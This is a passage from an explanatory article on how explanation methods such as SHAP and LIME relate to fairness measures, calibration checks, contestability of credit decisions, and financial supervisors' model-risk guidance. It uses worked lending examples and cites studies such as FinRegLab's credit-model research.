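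Another common check is to change only the sensitive feature and see whether the decision changes. The flag model passes, since it would make the same prediction whichever group the auditor entered. Deck and colleagues object that this check ignores every relationship between the sensitive feature and the other features.

Deck and colleagues sorted the claims about explanations and fairness in the 175 papers into seven types. The vaguest is that explanations help achieve fairness, with no mention of which kind or how. Three concern measurable fairness: explanations supposedly help people report on it, find the sources of unfairness and reduce it. Another three concern people's own sense of fairness, which explanations supposedly inform, improve or help build into a model. Deck and colleagues found that many of these claims go beyond what the methods can do. They ask anyone making such a claim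 to name the method, the kind of fairness and who benefits.

### Measuring outcomes

The gap in the example is visible in the approval rates without any explanation method. Amri-Jouidel, Kemel and Mussard (2026), in *Shapley meets Rawls*, describe three main criteria for comparing a model's results between groups:

- **Independence**, also called demographic parity, requires equal approval rates.
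- **Separation**, also called equalised odds, requires equal approval rates among people who would repay, and equal approval rates among people who would default.
- **Sufficiency** requires equal default rates among people the model approves, and equal default rates among people it refuses.

Suppose the flag model's predictions are accurate, so that 90% of people with the flag and 10% of people without it would default, whichever group they belong to.

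| | Group X | Group Y | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved, of all applicants | 20% | 80% | Independence |
| Approved, of those who would repay | 69% | 97% | Separation |
| Approved, of those who would default | 3% | 31% | Separation |
| Would default, of those approved | 10% | 10% | Sufficiency |
| Would default, of those refused | 90% | 90% | Sufficiency |

The model satisfies sufficiency perfectly but fails the other two criteria by a wide margin. It refuses 31% of reliable members of Group X but only 3% of reliable members of Group Y. As Amri-Jouidel and colleagues note, a model cannot in general satisfy all three criteria at once, so someone has to choose between them on ethical grounds. SHAP scores cannot settle this choice, and they do not even show which criteria the model meets, because they do not take into account who repaid.

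A lender can check independence using only its decisions and the applicants' groups. To check the other two criteria, it also needs repayment outcomes, which it does not observe for applicants it refused.

US lenders commonly use two further measures, which Blattner and Spiess (2023), in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, apply to credit models. The adverse impact ratio divides the minority's approval rate by the majority's. A frequent benchmark is 0.8, and the flag model has a ratio of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 if Group X is the minority. The standardised mean difference compares the predictions themselves:

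$$\mathrm{SMD}=\frac{\text{average prediction for the minority}-\text{average prediction for the majority}}{\text{standard deviation of all predictions}}$$

The flag model's SMD is (0.74 − 0.26)/0.4 = 1.2. Practitioners consider an SMD of 0.5 medium to large and prefer values nearer 0.2. Unlike the SMD, the ratio of approval rates depends on where the lender sets its threshold. With the same model, a lender that approved everyone with a risk of up to 0.9 would have a perfect ratio of 1.

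In small groups, such measures can make chance differences look like discrimination. Suppose every applicant to a lender has a 60% chance of approval, whatever their group. In a group of only 20 people, there is a 13% chance that the lender approves nine or fewer, which puts the ratio below the 0.8 cut-off. A fixed cut-off can also miss real gaps in large groups. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) recommends replacing fixed cut-offs with statistical tests suited to the size of the group.

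Outcome measures are also a safer starting point for an audit than explanations, because the party being audited can make its explanations look harmless.

### Equal averages and unequal treatment

Equal averages do not guarantee equal treatment either. In the next model, half of each group lives in each of two neighbourhoods.

| Predicted risk | North | South | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group X | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
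| Group Y | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

The two groups have the same average and the same approval rate at any threshold. But in the North the lender refuses everyone in Group X and approves everyone in Group Y, and in the South it does the reverse. This is an interaction like the one in the second two-flag model. The SHAP score for group membership is +0.2 for half of Group X and −0.2 for the other half, so it averages zero. An auditor who compared approval rates within each neighbourhood would notice the problem immediately.

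Averages can also hide contributions that cancel. Suppose a model starts from a risk of 0.1 and adds 0.4 for a late payment and 0.4 for a short credit history. In Group X, 80% of people have a late payment and 20% have a short history, while in Group Y the percentages are reversed. If the two features are independent within each group, 16% of each group have a risk of 0.9, 68% have 0.5 and 16% have 0.1. The predictions have the same distribution in both groups, but for different reasons. Compared with the average across both groups, late payments raise the average risk in Group X and lower it in Group Y, and short histories do the opposite.

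Carlos Mougan Navarro and his co-workers proposed a test for such cases. Mougan, Ferrara and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Demographic Parity*, compare the distributions of explanations instead of the distributions of predictions. Under their definition, a model treats two groups equally if the lists of Shapley values have the same distribution in both. Mougan Navarro (2025), in *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions*, describes it as a way to check a model before anyone knows the true outcomes. The test works as follows:

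1. Calculate the list of Shapley values for many people in each group.
2. Train a second model, the inspector, to guess a person's group from this list alone.
3. Measure how well it guesses, using the AUC. This is the probability that the inspector ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other, and pure guessing gives 0.5.
4. If the AUC is above 0.5 by more than chance would explain, conclude that the model treats the groups differently.

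In the example with late payments and short histories, each feature scores +0.2 for people who have it and −0.2 for people who don't. Someone with a late payment and a long history is 16 times as likely to be in Group X as in Group Y. The best possible inspector has an AUC of 0.90, even though the predictions alone would give it no information about the group. For the flag model, the AUC is 0.80.

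This test is stricter than demographic parity. By completeness, a prediction equals the average prediction plus the sum of the person's scores, so if the lists of scores have the same distribution in both groups, the predictions do too. The example shows that the predictions can have the same distribution even when the lists don't. Training an inspector on explanations also has an advantage over training it on the raw data, because the groups may differ in many features that the model ignores. Interventional SHAP gives those features a score of zero for everyone, so the inspector can't use them.

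However, the test does not flag the neighbourhood model. Everyone with a risk of 0.9 has a score of +0.2 for group and +0.2 for neighbourhood, and everyone with a risk of 0.1 has −0.2 for both. Each group has equal numbers of people at the two risk levels, so the lists have the same distribution in both groups and the best inspector has an AUC of 0.5. The model meets the definition of equal treatment even though it uses group directly and reverses its effect between neighbourhoods. Running the test separately in each neighbourhood would give an AUC of 1, but an auditor would first have to suspect that neighbourhood mattered.

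Another objection is that the definition finds unequal treatment where many people would see none. The model that uses late payments and short histories applies one formula to everyone, but it fails the test because the groups have different credit histories. Almost any model that uses a feature on which groups differ will fail too. Ferrara defends the strict reading, in which equal treatment means that a model's logic does not depend on the group, directly or through proxies. But he also criticises demographic parity for counting gaps that come from legitimate features, such as education in hiring, and the stricter test counts those gaps too.

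Ferrara describes a separate method, CONDOR, for auditors who want to control for legitimate features. It works on rankings and needs no access to the model. It removes whatever the legitimate features can predict from both the ranking and the protected attribute, then measures whether the remainders are related. A relationship would mean that people with the same legitimate features get different ranks depending on their group. The auditor still has to decide which features are legitimate, because the flag model would pass this test if the flag counted as one of them.

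### Dividing a measured gap among the features

Once an auditor has measured a gap between two groups' average predictions, importance scores can show which features account for it. By completeness, the gap equals the sum of the differences between the groups' average scores for each feature. In the flag model, the flag's interventional SHAP score averages +0.24 in Group X and −0.24 in Group Y, which accounts for the entire gap of 0.48. In a model with hundreds of features, the auditor can use this calculation to pick a short list of features to examine first.

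Amri-Jouidel and colleagues apply the Shapley formula to the fairness measure itself, following earlier work that began in 2020. They proceed in two stages. In the first, the players are the groups instead of the features, and the quantity to divide is a rate such as the approval rate, relative to that of a random classifier. For two groups, the result is

$$\varphi_1=\tfrac12\big[v(\text{both})+v(1)-v(2)\big],\qquad \varphi_2=\tfrac12\big[v(\text{both})+v(2)-v(1)\big]$$

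where $v(1)$ is the relative rate for Group 1 alone and $v(\text{both})$ is the relative rate for everyone. In the flag model, the approval rates of 0.2 and 0.8 become 0.4 and 1.6 when divided by a random classifier's 0.5. The groups' Shapley values are therefore −0.1 and 1.1. Their difference, −1.2, is just 0.4 − 1.6, the original gap in other units. With two groups, the first stage by itself adds nothing to the approval rates.

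The second stage divides each group's value among the features, again with the Shapley formula. Subtracting one group's contributions from the other's shows how much each feature increases or reduces the gap. The method also works for the error rates used in separation and sufficiency, so an auditor can ask why reliable applicants from one group are refused more often.

Contributions can cancel here too. Amri-Jouidel and colleagues point out that a model with no overall gap may still have features that favour different groups. Equal contributions are guaranteed only if the criterion holds for every subset of the features, not just the full set.

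The paper tests the method on US census income data, with men and women as the groups. It applies the Shapley value and four related formulas that divide the total differently, then takes a majority vote. All five show a gap between the sexes, and most show that age and weekly working hours counted against women and that marital status counted against men. The paper also derives statistical tests for whether a feature's contribution differs between groups. These tests gave results consistent with repeated resampling of the data and took less time to run.

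The best way to narrow a gap in approval rates depends partly on whether a feature raises or lowers each group's rate. If income raises both men's and women's rates, but men's by more, reducing its influence would narrow the gap by lowering both rates. If marital status raises men's rate and lowers women's, reducing its influence would narrow the gap by lowering men's rate and raising women's. A regulator who wants to avoid making women worse off would prefer the second change. This reasoning assumes that the model would otherwise behave as before, which may not be true after retraining.

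Dividing the gap among features also doesn't show whether a feature's influence is justified. The flag would account for the same 0.48 even if people with the flag defaulted no more often than anyone else. To justify using the flag, the lender needs evidence about repayment.

### What happened when lenders' tools named the drivers of a gap

FinRegLab, a US nonprofit research centre, used real credit files to test whether such lists of features help make models fairer. Blattner and Spiess, both then at Stanford, led the research. Its funders included JPMorgan Chase and the Mastercard Center for Inclusive Growth.

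The data came from one of the three nationwide US credit bureaus. The models predicted which credit card applicants from 2011–12 would default within two years. The researchers used about half of the sample of just over 600,000 applicants for training and the rest for testing. The files described debts, payment histories, credit limits and recent applications for credit. The bureau does not record race, so the researchers inferred it from surnames and addresses. They compared Black and Hispanic applicants, who made up about a fifth of the sample, with non-Hispanic White applicants. About 22% of the minority applicants in the test data defaulted, compared with 13% of the others.

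The researchers built four models themselves. The table shows each model's ranking accuracy (AUC), adverse impact ratio and SMD. The adverse impact ratios are based on approval thresholds set to target a 5% predicted default rate among approved applicants.

| Model | Features | AUC | Adverse impact ratio | SMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 44 | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| Small neural network | 44 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.56 |
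| Gradient boosting | 652 | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| Larger neural network | 652 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.55 |

All four models had large disparities, though none had data on race. The more complex models were more accurate and no less fair than the simple ones. Blattner and Spiess warn that lenders' own models probably have smaller disparities, because lenders test and revise their models before use.

Seven companies that sell tools for examining models took part: Arthur, Fiddler, H2O.ai, RelationalAI, SolasAI, Stratyfy and Zest AI. The researchers added their own versions of SHAP, LIME and permutation importance. Each participant in the first task had to name the ten features that contributed most to the disparity in each model.

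To check whether the tools had listed the right features, the researchers reweighted the applicants so that a listed feature had the same distribution in both groups, then measured the disparity again. If a list included bankruptcies, for example, they compared groups in which bankruptcies were equally common. They did the same with features chosen at random.

| Basis of the list | Lists submitted | Beat random features | Average rise in adverse impact ratio |
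|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP and correlation with race | 6 | 98% | 0.17 |
| LIME or permutation importance, and correlation with race | 2 | 88% | 0.17 |
| No importance scores | 3 | 19% | 0.06 |

Importance scores helped here. Of the three methods that didn't use them, one looked for features that predict race without checking whether the credit model relied on those features. The other two altered or removed the data for one feature at a time and measured how the disparity changed. The successful methods looked for features that were both related to race and important to the model. They worked about equally well with SHAP and with other scores.

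Blattner and Spiess acknowledge that this test has an important limitation, because reweighting people by bankruptcies also changes everything that goes with bankruptcies, such as missed payments. So they ran a second test, in which they changed only the ten named features in the direction that should help minority applicants. In the logistic regression, the average SMD fell from 0.57 to 0.05. In the gradient-boosting model, it fell only to 0.51, and the adverse impact ratio worsened from 0.63 to 0.51. Ten features are a small part of a model with 652, and in a complex model the same change can lower some applicants' predicted risk and raise others'.

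The tools often listed different features. For the two complex models, pairs of SHAP-based lists shared only about two of their ten features on average. Lists from the tools that did best in the tests shared almost six. Grouping similar features, such as different measures of loan balance, increased the overlap.

The researchers then asked the companies for alternative models with smaller disparities and similar accuracy, which US lenders look for as part of their fair-lending checks. Two of the responses were to drop the features most closely tied to the disparity and retrain. For the gradient-boosting model, one of these reduced the disparity but lost a lot of accuracy, and the other lost accuracy without reducing the disparity. A third response was to give some training cases more weight than others, which changed almost nothing.

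Both failures can happen with the flag model. Suppose the lender drops the flag and retrains. If the credit file contains another item that nearly always accompanies the flag, the new model will use that item and the gap will remain. If nothing else in the file is related to the flag, the new model will predict 0.5 for everyone. This removes the gap, but the lender can no longer use the model to predict who will repay.

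**How did automated searches compare?** Three other methods looked for fairer models automatically:

- The researchers' own method, joint optimisation, trained the model to minimise its prediction error plus $\lambda$ times its SMD. Increasing the weight $\lambda$ produces a series of models that are fairer but less accurate.
- A company combined joint optimisation with adversarial debiasing, in which a second model tries to guess the applicant's group from the predictions and the credit model learns to prevent this.
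- A third method tried many combinations of features and training settings without using race, so that a separate team could compare the resulting models for accuracy and fairness.

All three methods did much better than dropping features. In the first round, they typically raised the adverse impact ratio by about 10 percentage points and lowered the AUC by about 2.5 points. With a maximum predicted risk of 20%, the original gradient-boosting models approved about 56% of minority applicants and 78% of the others. The fairest alternatives raised the minority's approval rate by 10, 11 and 20 points, and the majority's by 2, 0 and 8 points. They wrongly refused fewer minority applicants but approved more who later defaulted. No method was best for every model and every fairness measure.

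The improvements carried over to a second set of applicants, 28% of whom belonged to the minority. The researchers also had companies repeat the search on these new data without information about race. Reaching the same level of fairness then lowered AUC by another 1 or 2 points. This matters to lenders who worry that using race during training would itself be unlawful.

Dropping features did improve some versions of the logistic regression, but partly because the researchers replaced the missing features with others from the full set of 652. Among the models that companies had built themselves, one feature-dropping strategy greatly improved the adverse impact ratio, but not the SMD. The study tested only a handful of feature-dropping strategies, and the companies could not see what some of the features meant, which limited their use of expert judgement. The results therefore show that mechanically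 deleting the top features is a poor method, but an experienced analyst might still find the list useful.

Blattner and Spiess still think such lists can help a lender notice features whose role needs justification, or features so closely tied to race that they effectively substitute for it. An automated search could leave these features in the model, but a person reviewing the list might object to them even if the overall gap was small.

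The researchers also used SHAP to choose which features to hold constant when comparing groups. They took the five most important features, split each at its median and compared minority and majority applicants within the 32 resulting categories. For the gradient-boosting model, the gap in average predicted risk shrank from 12 percentage points to 2. Differences in these five features therefore accounted for most of the gap. This does not show that the gap was justified, because the same calculation would reduce the flag model's gap to zero.

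### Explanations that are less faithful for some groups

Explanations can match the model less closely for one group of people than for another. Deck and colleagues cite two research teams, led by Aparna Balagopalan and Jessica Dai, who argue that these differences in fidelity are a form of unfairness in their own right. Only a few of the papers Deck and colleagues reviewed considered the issue.

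An average can hide a difference in fidelity between groups. Suppose a simple explanatory model reproduces a lender's decisions for 98% of the majority, who make up 80% of applicants, but for only 78% of the minority. Its overall fidelity is 94%, which looks good, yet the explanation would be wrong for more than one in five minority applicants. The lender can detect this by measuring fidelity separately for each group, which requires no new method.

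Explanations may also be less accurate for groups whose outcomes the model predicts less accurately. In the FinRegLab study, all the models ranked minority applicants less accurately than majority applicants, with an AUC lower by 0.05 or 0.06. Wang and colleagues found that more accurate models tend to have explanations closer to the truth about the data. They compared whole models, not groups of people within one model, so their finding is a reason to check whether explanations are less accurate for minority applicants, but not evidence that they are.

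The advice people receive can also be unequal. Deck and colleagues describe work on the fairness of recourse, meaning what a person can change to get a better decision. The lender's formula from the beginning has an approval threshold of 34 and gives 0.4 points for every £1,000 of income. Two groups could have the same approval rate, while refused members of one typically score 32 and those of the other typically score 20. A typical refused applicant in the first group would need another £5,000 of income to qualify, and one in the second would need another £35,000. Neither approval rates nor a list of features ranked by importance would reveal this difference.

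## Finding wrong risk estimates and wrong decisions

A lending model can treat every group alike and still give wrong estimates of applicants' risks. SHAP and LIME cannot reveal this by themselves because they do not use data on who repaid.

### An error that leaves the scores unchanged

Suppose a model predicts default from one yes/no feature, whether the applicant has repaid an earlier loan. After training, someone reverses the coding of this field by mistake, so the model now gives higher risk estimates to applicants who repaid than to those who didn't.

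| Repaid an earlier loan | Applicants | Predicted risk | Predicted defaults | Actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 200 | 0.6 | 120 | 40 |
| No | 200 | 0.2 | 40 | 120 |
| Total | 400 | 0.4 | 160 | 160 |

The total is exactly right, so a lender that checked only the total would find nothing wrong. SHAP gives the feature a score of +0.2 for applicants who repaid an earlier loan and −0.2 for those who didn't, and LIME gives it a coefficient of 0.4. These numbers describe the model correctly, but they would be the same if the actual defaults had been 120 and 40, or if everybody had repaid.

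A calibration check finds the error by comparing two averages within a group $G$ of $n$ people:

$$\frac1n\sum_{i\in G}\hat p_i\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac1n\sum_{i\in G}y_i$$

Here $\hat p_i$ is a person's predicted risk, and $y_i$ is 1 if they defaulted and 0 if they didn't. For people who repaid an earlier loan, the average predicted risk is 60%, but only 20% defaulted. Chance cannot explain this difference, because if the true risk were 60%, the number of defaults among 200 people would almost always fall between 100 and 140. Chance could explain such a difference in a very small group, as with approval rates, and the check is impossible for a single applicant. If someone with a predicted risk of 60% repays, the prediction could still be right, since 40 in every 100 such people should repay.

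Permutation importance does use outcomes, and the error affects it. The average squared difference between prediction and outcome is 0.36 with the data intact and 0.28 after shuffling the feature. The model's reliance on the feature is the ratio of the second number to the first, 0.78. A ratio below 1 means the model predicts better when the feature carries no information.

Lenders do not observe outcomes for the applicants they refuse, so a lender that refused everyone with a risk above 0.5 would never learn that 160 people in the first group would have repaid. It would lend to the second group and see 120 defaults instead of the 40 it expected. It could use its records to find the risks it had underestimated, but not the ones it had overestimated, which a refused applicant would want to contest.

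### Choosing where to test

Even with complete records, a lender has to decide which groups to check. Thirty yes/no features define more than a billion groups, far more than the number of applicants any lender has. Importance scores can narrow the search. For example, if a credit officer saw that repaying an earlier loan raised the predicted risk, they would find this odd, check calibration for that feature and discover the reversed field.

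The officer would not notice the error if the feature's name were a meaningless code, or if the error ran in a plausible direction. Suppose the model predicted a default risk of 0.2 for people who had repaid an earlier loan and 0.6 for the others, while both groups actually defaulted at a rate of 0.4. The total would again be right and the scores would look sensible, but both estimates would be wrong by 20 percentage points.

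Andrew Selbst and Solon Barocas argued in 2018 that people can find a model's faults by combining explanations with their own intuitions. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) illustrates this with German Credit, a public dataset of 1,000 borrowers. A decision tree of unlimited depth rejected an applicant who requested a loan of 1,344, in the dataset's units, but would have approved the same person for 1,382. LIME gave the requested amount a positive weight. If asking for more money does not make an otherwise identical borrower safer, at least one of the tree's two decisions must be wrong.

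A reviewer would be right to distrust this deep tree. It classified 68% of the test cases correctly, while approving everybody would have scored 70%, and it refused 26% of the creditworthy applicants. A tree limited to three levels scored 73% and refused 7% of the creditworthy applicants. The deep tree's odd treatment of larger loans is a useful clue that it is poor, but the accuracy figures are much stronger evidence because they use outcomes.

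Intuitions can also be wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues point out that very high incomes may go with irregular self-employment, so a model could be right to treat them as riskier. Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025), in *Managing explanations*, a paper from the Bank for International Settlements' Financial Stability Institute, cite a similar warning from two Dutch financial authorities that a model's results may be unintuitive and still be better estimates than those of traditional models. A surprising score is therefore a reason to test the model against actual outcomes, which can show whether the model or the reviewer was mistaken. Reviewers must first notice that a score is surprising, and finding out whether they do requires experiments with people.

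According to *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026), some philosophers of science think that explanations work best as a sanity check on a model's reliability, and that cleaning the data better or detecting unusual inputs is often more efficient.

### What counts as a wrong decision

Someone refused a loan wants to know about that one decision, and a model that is accurate on average may still have got it wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues define two ways for a decision to be correct. Both are relative to the lender's own aims, whether or not those aims are just.

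- A decision is **normatively correct** if it matches what the person would actually do. The lender should approve exactly those who would repay.
- A decision is **epistemically correct** if it matches what the person's true features warrant. The lender should approve if $p(x)>\tau$, where $p(x)$ is the true probability that someone with features $x$ repays and $\tau$ is the lowest probability the lender accepts.

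The lender's actual rule is to approve if $\hat p(\tilde x)>\tau$. It can lead to a wrong decision if the model's probability estimate $\hat p$ is inaccurate, or if the file's record of the person, $\tilde x$, is wrong or incomplete.

In the example with the reversed field, applicants who repaid an earlier loan have an 80% chance of repaying again, but the model estimates 40%. With a threshold of 50%, all 200 refusals in this group are epistemically wrong, and 160 of them are also normatively wrong. The other 40 applicants would have defaulted, so refusing them was the right result even though the estimate was wrong. A refusal can also be epistemically correct but normatively wrong, for example if everything in an applicant's file points to default, but the applicant later wins the lottery and would have repaid.

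Freiesleben and colleagues then rank the grounds on which someone could contest a decision, from strongest to weakest:

| Level | What the person can show | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | The decision misjudges what they would do | Relevant facts that the model left out |
| Epistemic contestability | The decision misjudges what their features warrant | Errors in the file; disagreement among equally good models |
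| Somewhere contestability | The model would make an epistemically wrong decision about someone similar | Counterfactuals or anchors, plus a correct intuition |
| Somewhere inaccuracy | The model's estimate is off for someone similar | LIME, plus a correct intuition |

The similar person in the two lowest levels may be hypothetical. Most models are wrong about someone, so establishing either level is weak evidence that a particular refusal should be reversed.

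### Why the explanations point only to an error nearby

Freiesleben and colleagues pair each type of explanation with an intuition: similar people should get the same decision (continuity), more of a good thing should not hurt (monotonicity), or certain facts are enough to settle a case (reasons). They prove that if an explanation conflicts with a correct intuition, the model makes an error somewhere in the neighbourhood of the applicant's case. They also show with a small model that the decision for the applicant can still be right.

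The model has one feature, $x$, which is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the true chance of repayment equals $x$. The model's estimate is $2x$ when $x$ is below 0.5 and $2-2x$ otherwise, so it rises from 0 to 1 at $x = 0.5$ and then falls back to 0. The lender approves anyone with an estimate above 0.5, and "nearby" means within 0.1.

| Applicant | True chance | Estimate | Decision | Explanation | Intuition it conflicts with | Where the error is |
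|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x=0.20$ | 0.20 | 0.40 | Refused, correctly | Counterfactual: approved at 0.26 | Both should get the same decision | The approval at 0.26 |
| $x=0.60$ | 0.60 | 0.80 | Approved, correctly | LIME: slope of −2 | A higher $x$ should help | The estimates, but no nearby decision |
| $x=0.55$ | 0.55 | 0.90 | Approved, correctly | Anchor: approves everyone between 0.25 and 0.75 | Anyone below 0.5 should be refused | The approvals just below 0.5 |

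LIME ranks lowest because of the second case, where its slope has the wrong sign and its line fits the model perfectly, yet everyone within 0.1 of this applicant gets the right decision. For LIME to establish even an inaccuracy, the theorem requires the line's mean squared error to be smaller than the variance that the feature's own term adds to the line. Otherwise the wrong sign could come from a bad fit to a correct model.

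Freiesleben and colleagues reject a counterfactual version of SHAP even for the lowest level. Its scores depend heavily on the model's outputs for cases far from the applicant's, so a surprising score doesn't necessarily mean that the model's outputs for similar cases are wrong.

The anchor counterexample has a gap because its rule about people below 0.5 does not cover the applicant, who is at 0.55. If a correct rule covered the applicant and required the opposite decision, the decision would be wrong, and the applicant could show this from the rule and the file without an anchor. The hard part would be proving that the rule has no exceptions. For example, large debts can outweigh a very high salary, though many people think such a salary is enough for a loan.

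These results also concern proof, and weaker evidence can still be useful. When a continuity conflict is genuine, exactly one of the two decisions is wrong. If a model is right about 95% of applicants, a genuine conflict could raise the chance that a particular refusal is wrong from 5% to nearly half. The increase would probably be smaller, because a program that searches thousands of hypothetical cases for the nearest approval tends to find cases the model handles oddly, so the approval is more likely to be wrong than the refusal.

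Genuine conflicts are also hard to recognise. Under the lender's formula given at the beginning, someone who scores 33.9 misses the threshold of 34 but would pass with £250 more income. The lender has made no mistake, since every threshold separates some people who are almost identical.

### Evidence that could reverse a decision

Freiesleben and colleagues propose three other kinds of evidence, none of which requires importance scores.

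**Disagreement among equally good models.** Suppose a lender repeats its whole training procedure 25 times with different random seeds, and 10 of the resulting models would approve a certain applicant while 15 would refuse. If approval is epistemically correct, 15 models are wrong about this person. If refusal is correct, 10 are wrong. Either way, the procedure has at least a 40% chance of producing a model that gets this applicant wrong. In general,

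$$\Pr(\text{wrong})\ge\min\{\Pr(\text{approve}),\Pr(\text{refuse})\}$$

where the probabilities are over models that the procedure could have produced. A small set of models tends to underestimate this bound.

However, the bound describes the procedure, not the individual refusal. If refusal is correct, the deployed model was right to refuse, no matter how many of the alternatives disagree. Freiesleben and colleagues reply that all the models have an equal claim to be right, so the lender has no good reason to prefer the one that refused. This supports the claim that the lender cannot justify the refusal, but it doesn't show that the refusal is mistaken. The models can also agree and be wrong. If the lender fed the reversed field to all 25 models, they could all refuse the same reliable borrowers, and the estimated bound would be zero.

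**Errors in the file.** The applicant in the first worked example scored 28, partly because the file recorded three years at the current address. If the true figure is six years, the score is 34, which is enough for approval under the lender's own rule. This is the strongest of the three arguments in practice, because a lender could reject it only by doubting its own model. To use it, people need to see the data the lender holds about them and to run the model on corrected values, which Freiesleben and colleagues call "what-if" access.

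**Facts the model left out.** A student whom a detection program accuses of cheating may have dated drafts, handwritten notes and a version history. This evidence might make the accusation unreasonable, even if it was reasonable given what the program measured. Freiesleben and colleagues appeal to the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's principle of total evidence, under which beliefs should rest on all available evidence. They also offer a theorem that better-informed decisions are, on average, wrong no more often than less-informed ones.

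As stated, the theorem holds only for a threshold of 50%. Suppose a lender requires a 90% chance of repayment and approves a group with a 92% chance, so 8% of its decisions are wrong. New information then splits the group into halves with repayment chances of 99% and 85%. The lender now refuses the second half, most of whom would have repaid, and 43% of its decisions are wrong. A 90% threshold makes sense only if a default costs the lender nine times as much as refusing someone who would have repaid. At that ratio, the new information cuts the total cost of wrong decisions by about a third, so it is still worth having. But a lender that uses more evidence may turn away more people who would have repaid.

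No lender has a model for every fact an applicant might bring, so the applicant has to argue that the new fact changes the risk, and the two sides end up negotiating. Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge that training many models is expensive, that what-if access could expose trade secrets, and that somebody has to read the extra evidence. But they question whether a lender should automate its decisions if these burdens keep it from letting people contest them. They also argue that European data protection law may already entitle people to this evidence.

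### Starting a review or overturning a decision

Huang and Grote view explanations more favourably because they apply a lower standard. Under their triggering standard, evidence has to show a serious possibility of error, which is enough to justify a review. They distinguish this from an overturn standard, which requires enough evidence to reverse the decision. Their paper therefore mostly answers a different question from that of Freiesleben and colleagues. The German Credit applicant could meet the triggering standard, since a model that prefers larger loans is odd enough to justify a review, but Freiesleben and colleagues are right that the oddity alone would not justify approving the loan.

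They differ more over who controls the evidence. Freiesleben and colleagues assume that lender and applicant share an interest in correct decisions, and leave hostile settings to future work. Huang and Grote assume a conflict of interest from the start, because a lender that reveals an error may lose trust or face legal claims. Many counterfactuals are true of any refusal, and a lender that chooses which one to disclose can pick a harmless one. They go through three kinds of fault:

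- **Discrimination.** Kyle Behm, a jobseeker with bipolar disorder, was turned down after personality tests. The counterfactual he needed was that he would have got an interview with a better test result, and he also had to show that his condition did not affect his work. Sometimes only a combination reveals the problem. A model might reject a candidate who would have succeeded as a white man, though changing only race or only sex would have made no difference. With five such yes/no characteristics, there are 31 combinations to test.
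- **A pattern that does not fit the person.** A model predicts that Yaojun, a vegan, is at high risk of chronic fatigue, and would not do so if he ate meat. Vegans often get too little iron, but Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to cause an excess of iron.
- **Errors in the data.** A bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because it has recorded her debts wrongly. A counterfactual about her debt-to-income ratio would alert her, but one about her savings would not. Showing her the file would be simpler and more reliable.

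Yaojun's case shows how an explanation can help someone find the left-out facts that Freiesleben and colleagues consider strong evidence. Without the counterfactual, he would not know that his iron levels mattered. But his thalassaemia diagnosis only undermines the model's apparent reason. His risk may still be high, because thalassaemia can itself cause anaemia and fatigue. He has grounds for a review, but a doctor would have to determine whether his risk is high.

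Huang and Grote propose letting people choose a limited number of counterfactual questions to put to the model, with help from case workers who know the model, the field and the law. The limit protects privacy, since someone with unlimited questions could reconstruct the model or infer other people's data. It also means people may run out of questions before they find the fault.

*Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) makes a similar proposal and supports it with 168 legal cases about automated decisions, 120 of them resolved. People who obtained evidence about how the system behaved won 101 of 109 resolved cases, while those who obtained none won 1 of 11. Stewart warns that selection almost certainly explains the difference, because strong cases are more likely both to obtain evidence and to succeed. The coding adds to the problem because, in borderline cases, Stewart counted people as having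 partial access if they could make specific, testable claims about the system, which is also a sign of a strong case.

### What financial supervisors ask for

Financial supervisors mainly want to know whether a whole model is fit for use. The Federal Reserve and two other US agencies issued *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* in April 2026 to replace guidance from 2011. It treats explanations and outcomes as separate parts of validation. Reviewers assess "conceptual soundness" by examining a model's design, assumptions and data. The agencies suggest that "interpretability measures" or comparisons with other models may be more practical when the underlying theory is hard to evaluate. In "outcomes analysis", banks compare the model's outputs with what happened, and persistent errors may call for recalibrating or rebuilding the model.

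A SHAP chart belongs under the first heading and a calibration check under the second, so doing one does not count as doing the other. The agencies let each bank choose the form of its outcomes analysis. A bank that compared only total predicted and actual defaults would pass the model with the reversed field, because both totals were 160. The guidance is not binding, is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and excludes generative and agentic AI.

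*Guideline E-23* (2025), from Canada's financial supervisor, OSFI, takes a similar approach and applies from May 2027. Before building an AI model, its owners should consider how much explainability the use requires and whether a "black box" needs other controls. Separate reviewers then assess the model's conceptual soundness and performance. The European Central Bank added a section on machine learning to its guide for the models banks use to calculate their capital. According to a summary by the law firm A&O Shearman, *ECB publishes revised guide to internal models* (2025), these models should be adequately explainable and perform well enough to justify their complexity.

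Pérez-Cruz and colleagues examined earlier guidelines from five countries and found that many did not mention explainability but implied it by requiring managers and validators to understand the models. Supervisors also demand closer scrutiny of riskier models and count complexity towards risk, so the demand for explanation is greatest for complex models, which are the hardest to explain.

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, whose paper gives their own views and not official policy, acknowledge that explanations from SHAP, LIME and similar methods can be unfaithful and unstable. They still want banks to use these methods, but recommend combining several and setting stricter standards for riskier uses. They also want developers to justify a complex model by comparing its performance with that of simpler ones in a range of scenarios.

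Their most contentious proposal is to let banks use some models that fall short of the explainability standard. The shortfall would have to be limited, and the model would have to perform clearly and significantly better than simpler models. In return, banks would test the model's stability often, monitor its outputs, strengthen human oversight and be ready to switch it off quickly. Much of the justification for using the model would then come from its measured performance instead of explanations.

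For models that determine how much capital a bank must hold, Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest allowing complex AI only for certain types of risk, or imposing a stricter output floor, which limits how far a bank's own model can lower its required capital below the standard method's result. A stricter floor would reduce the damage from underestimated risks even before the error showed up in explanations or outcomes.

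## Experiments with people who read explanations

An explanation can describe a model accurately and still fail to help the person who reads it. Experiments with readers have measured three outcomes that are easy to confuse:

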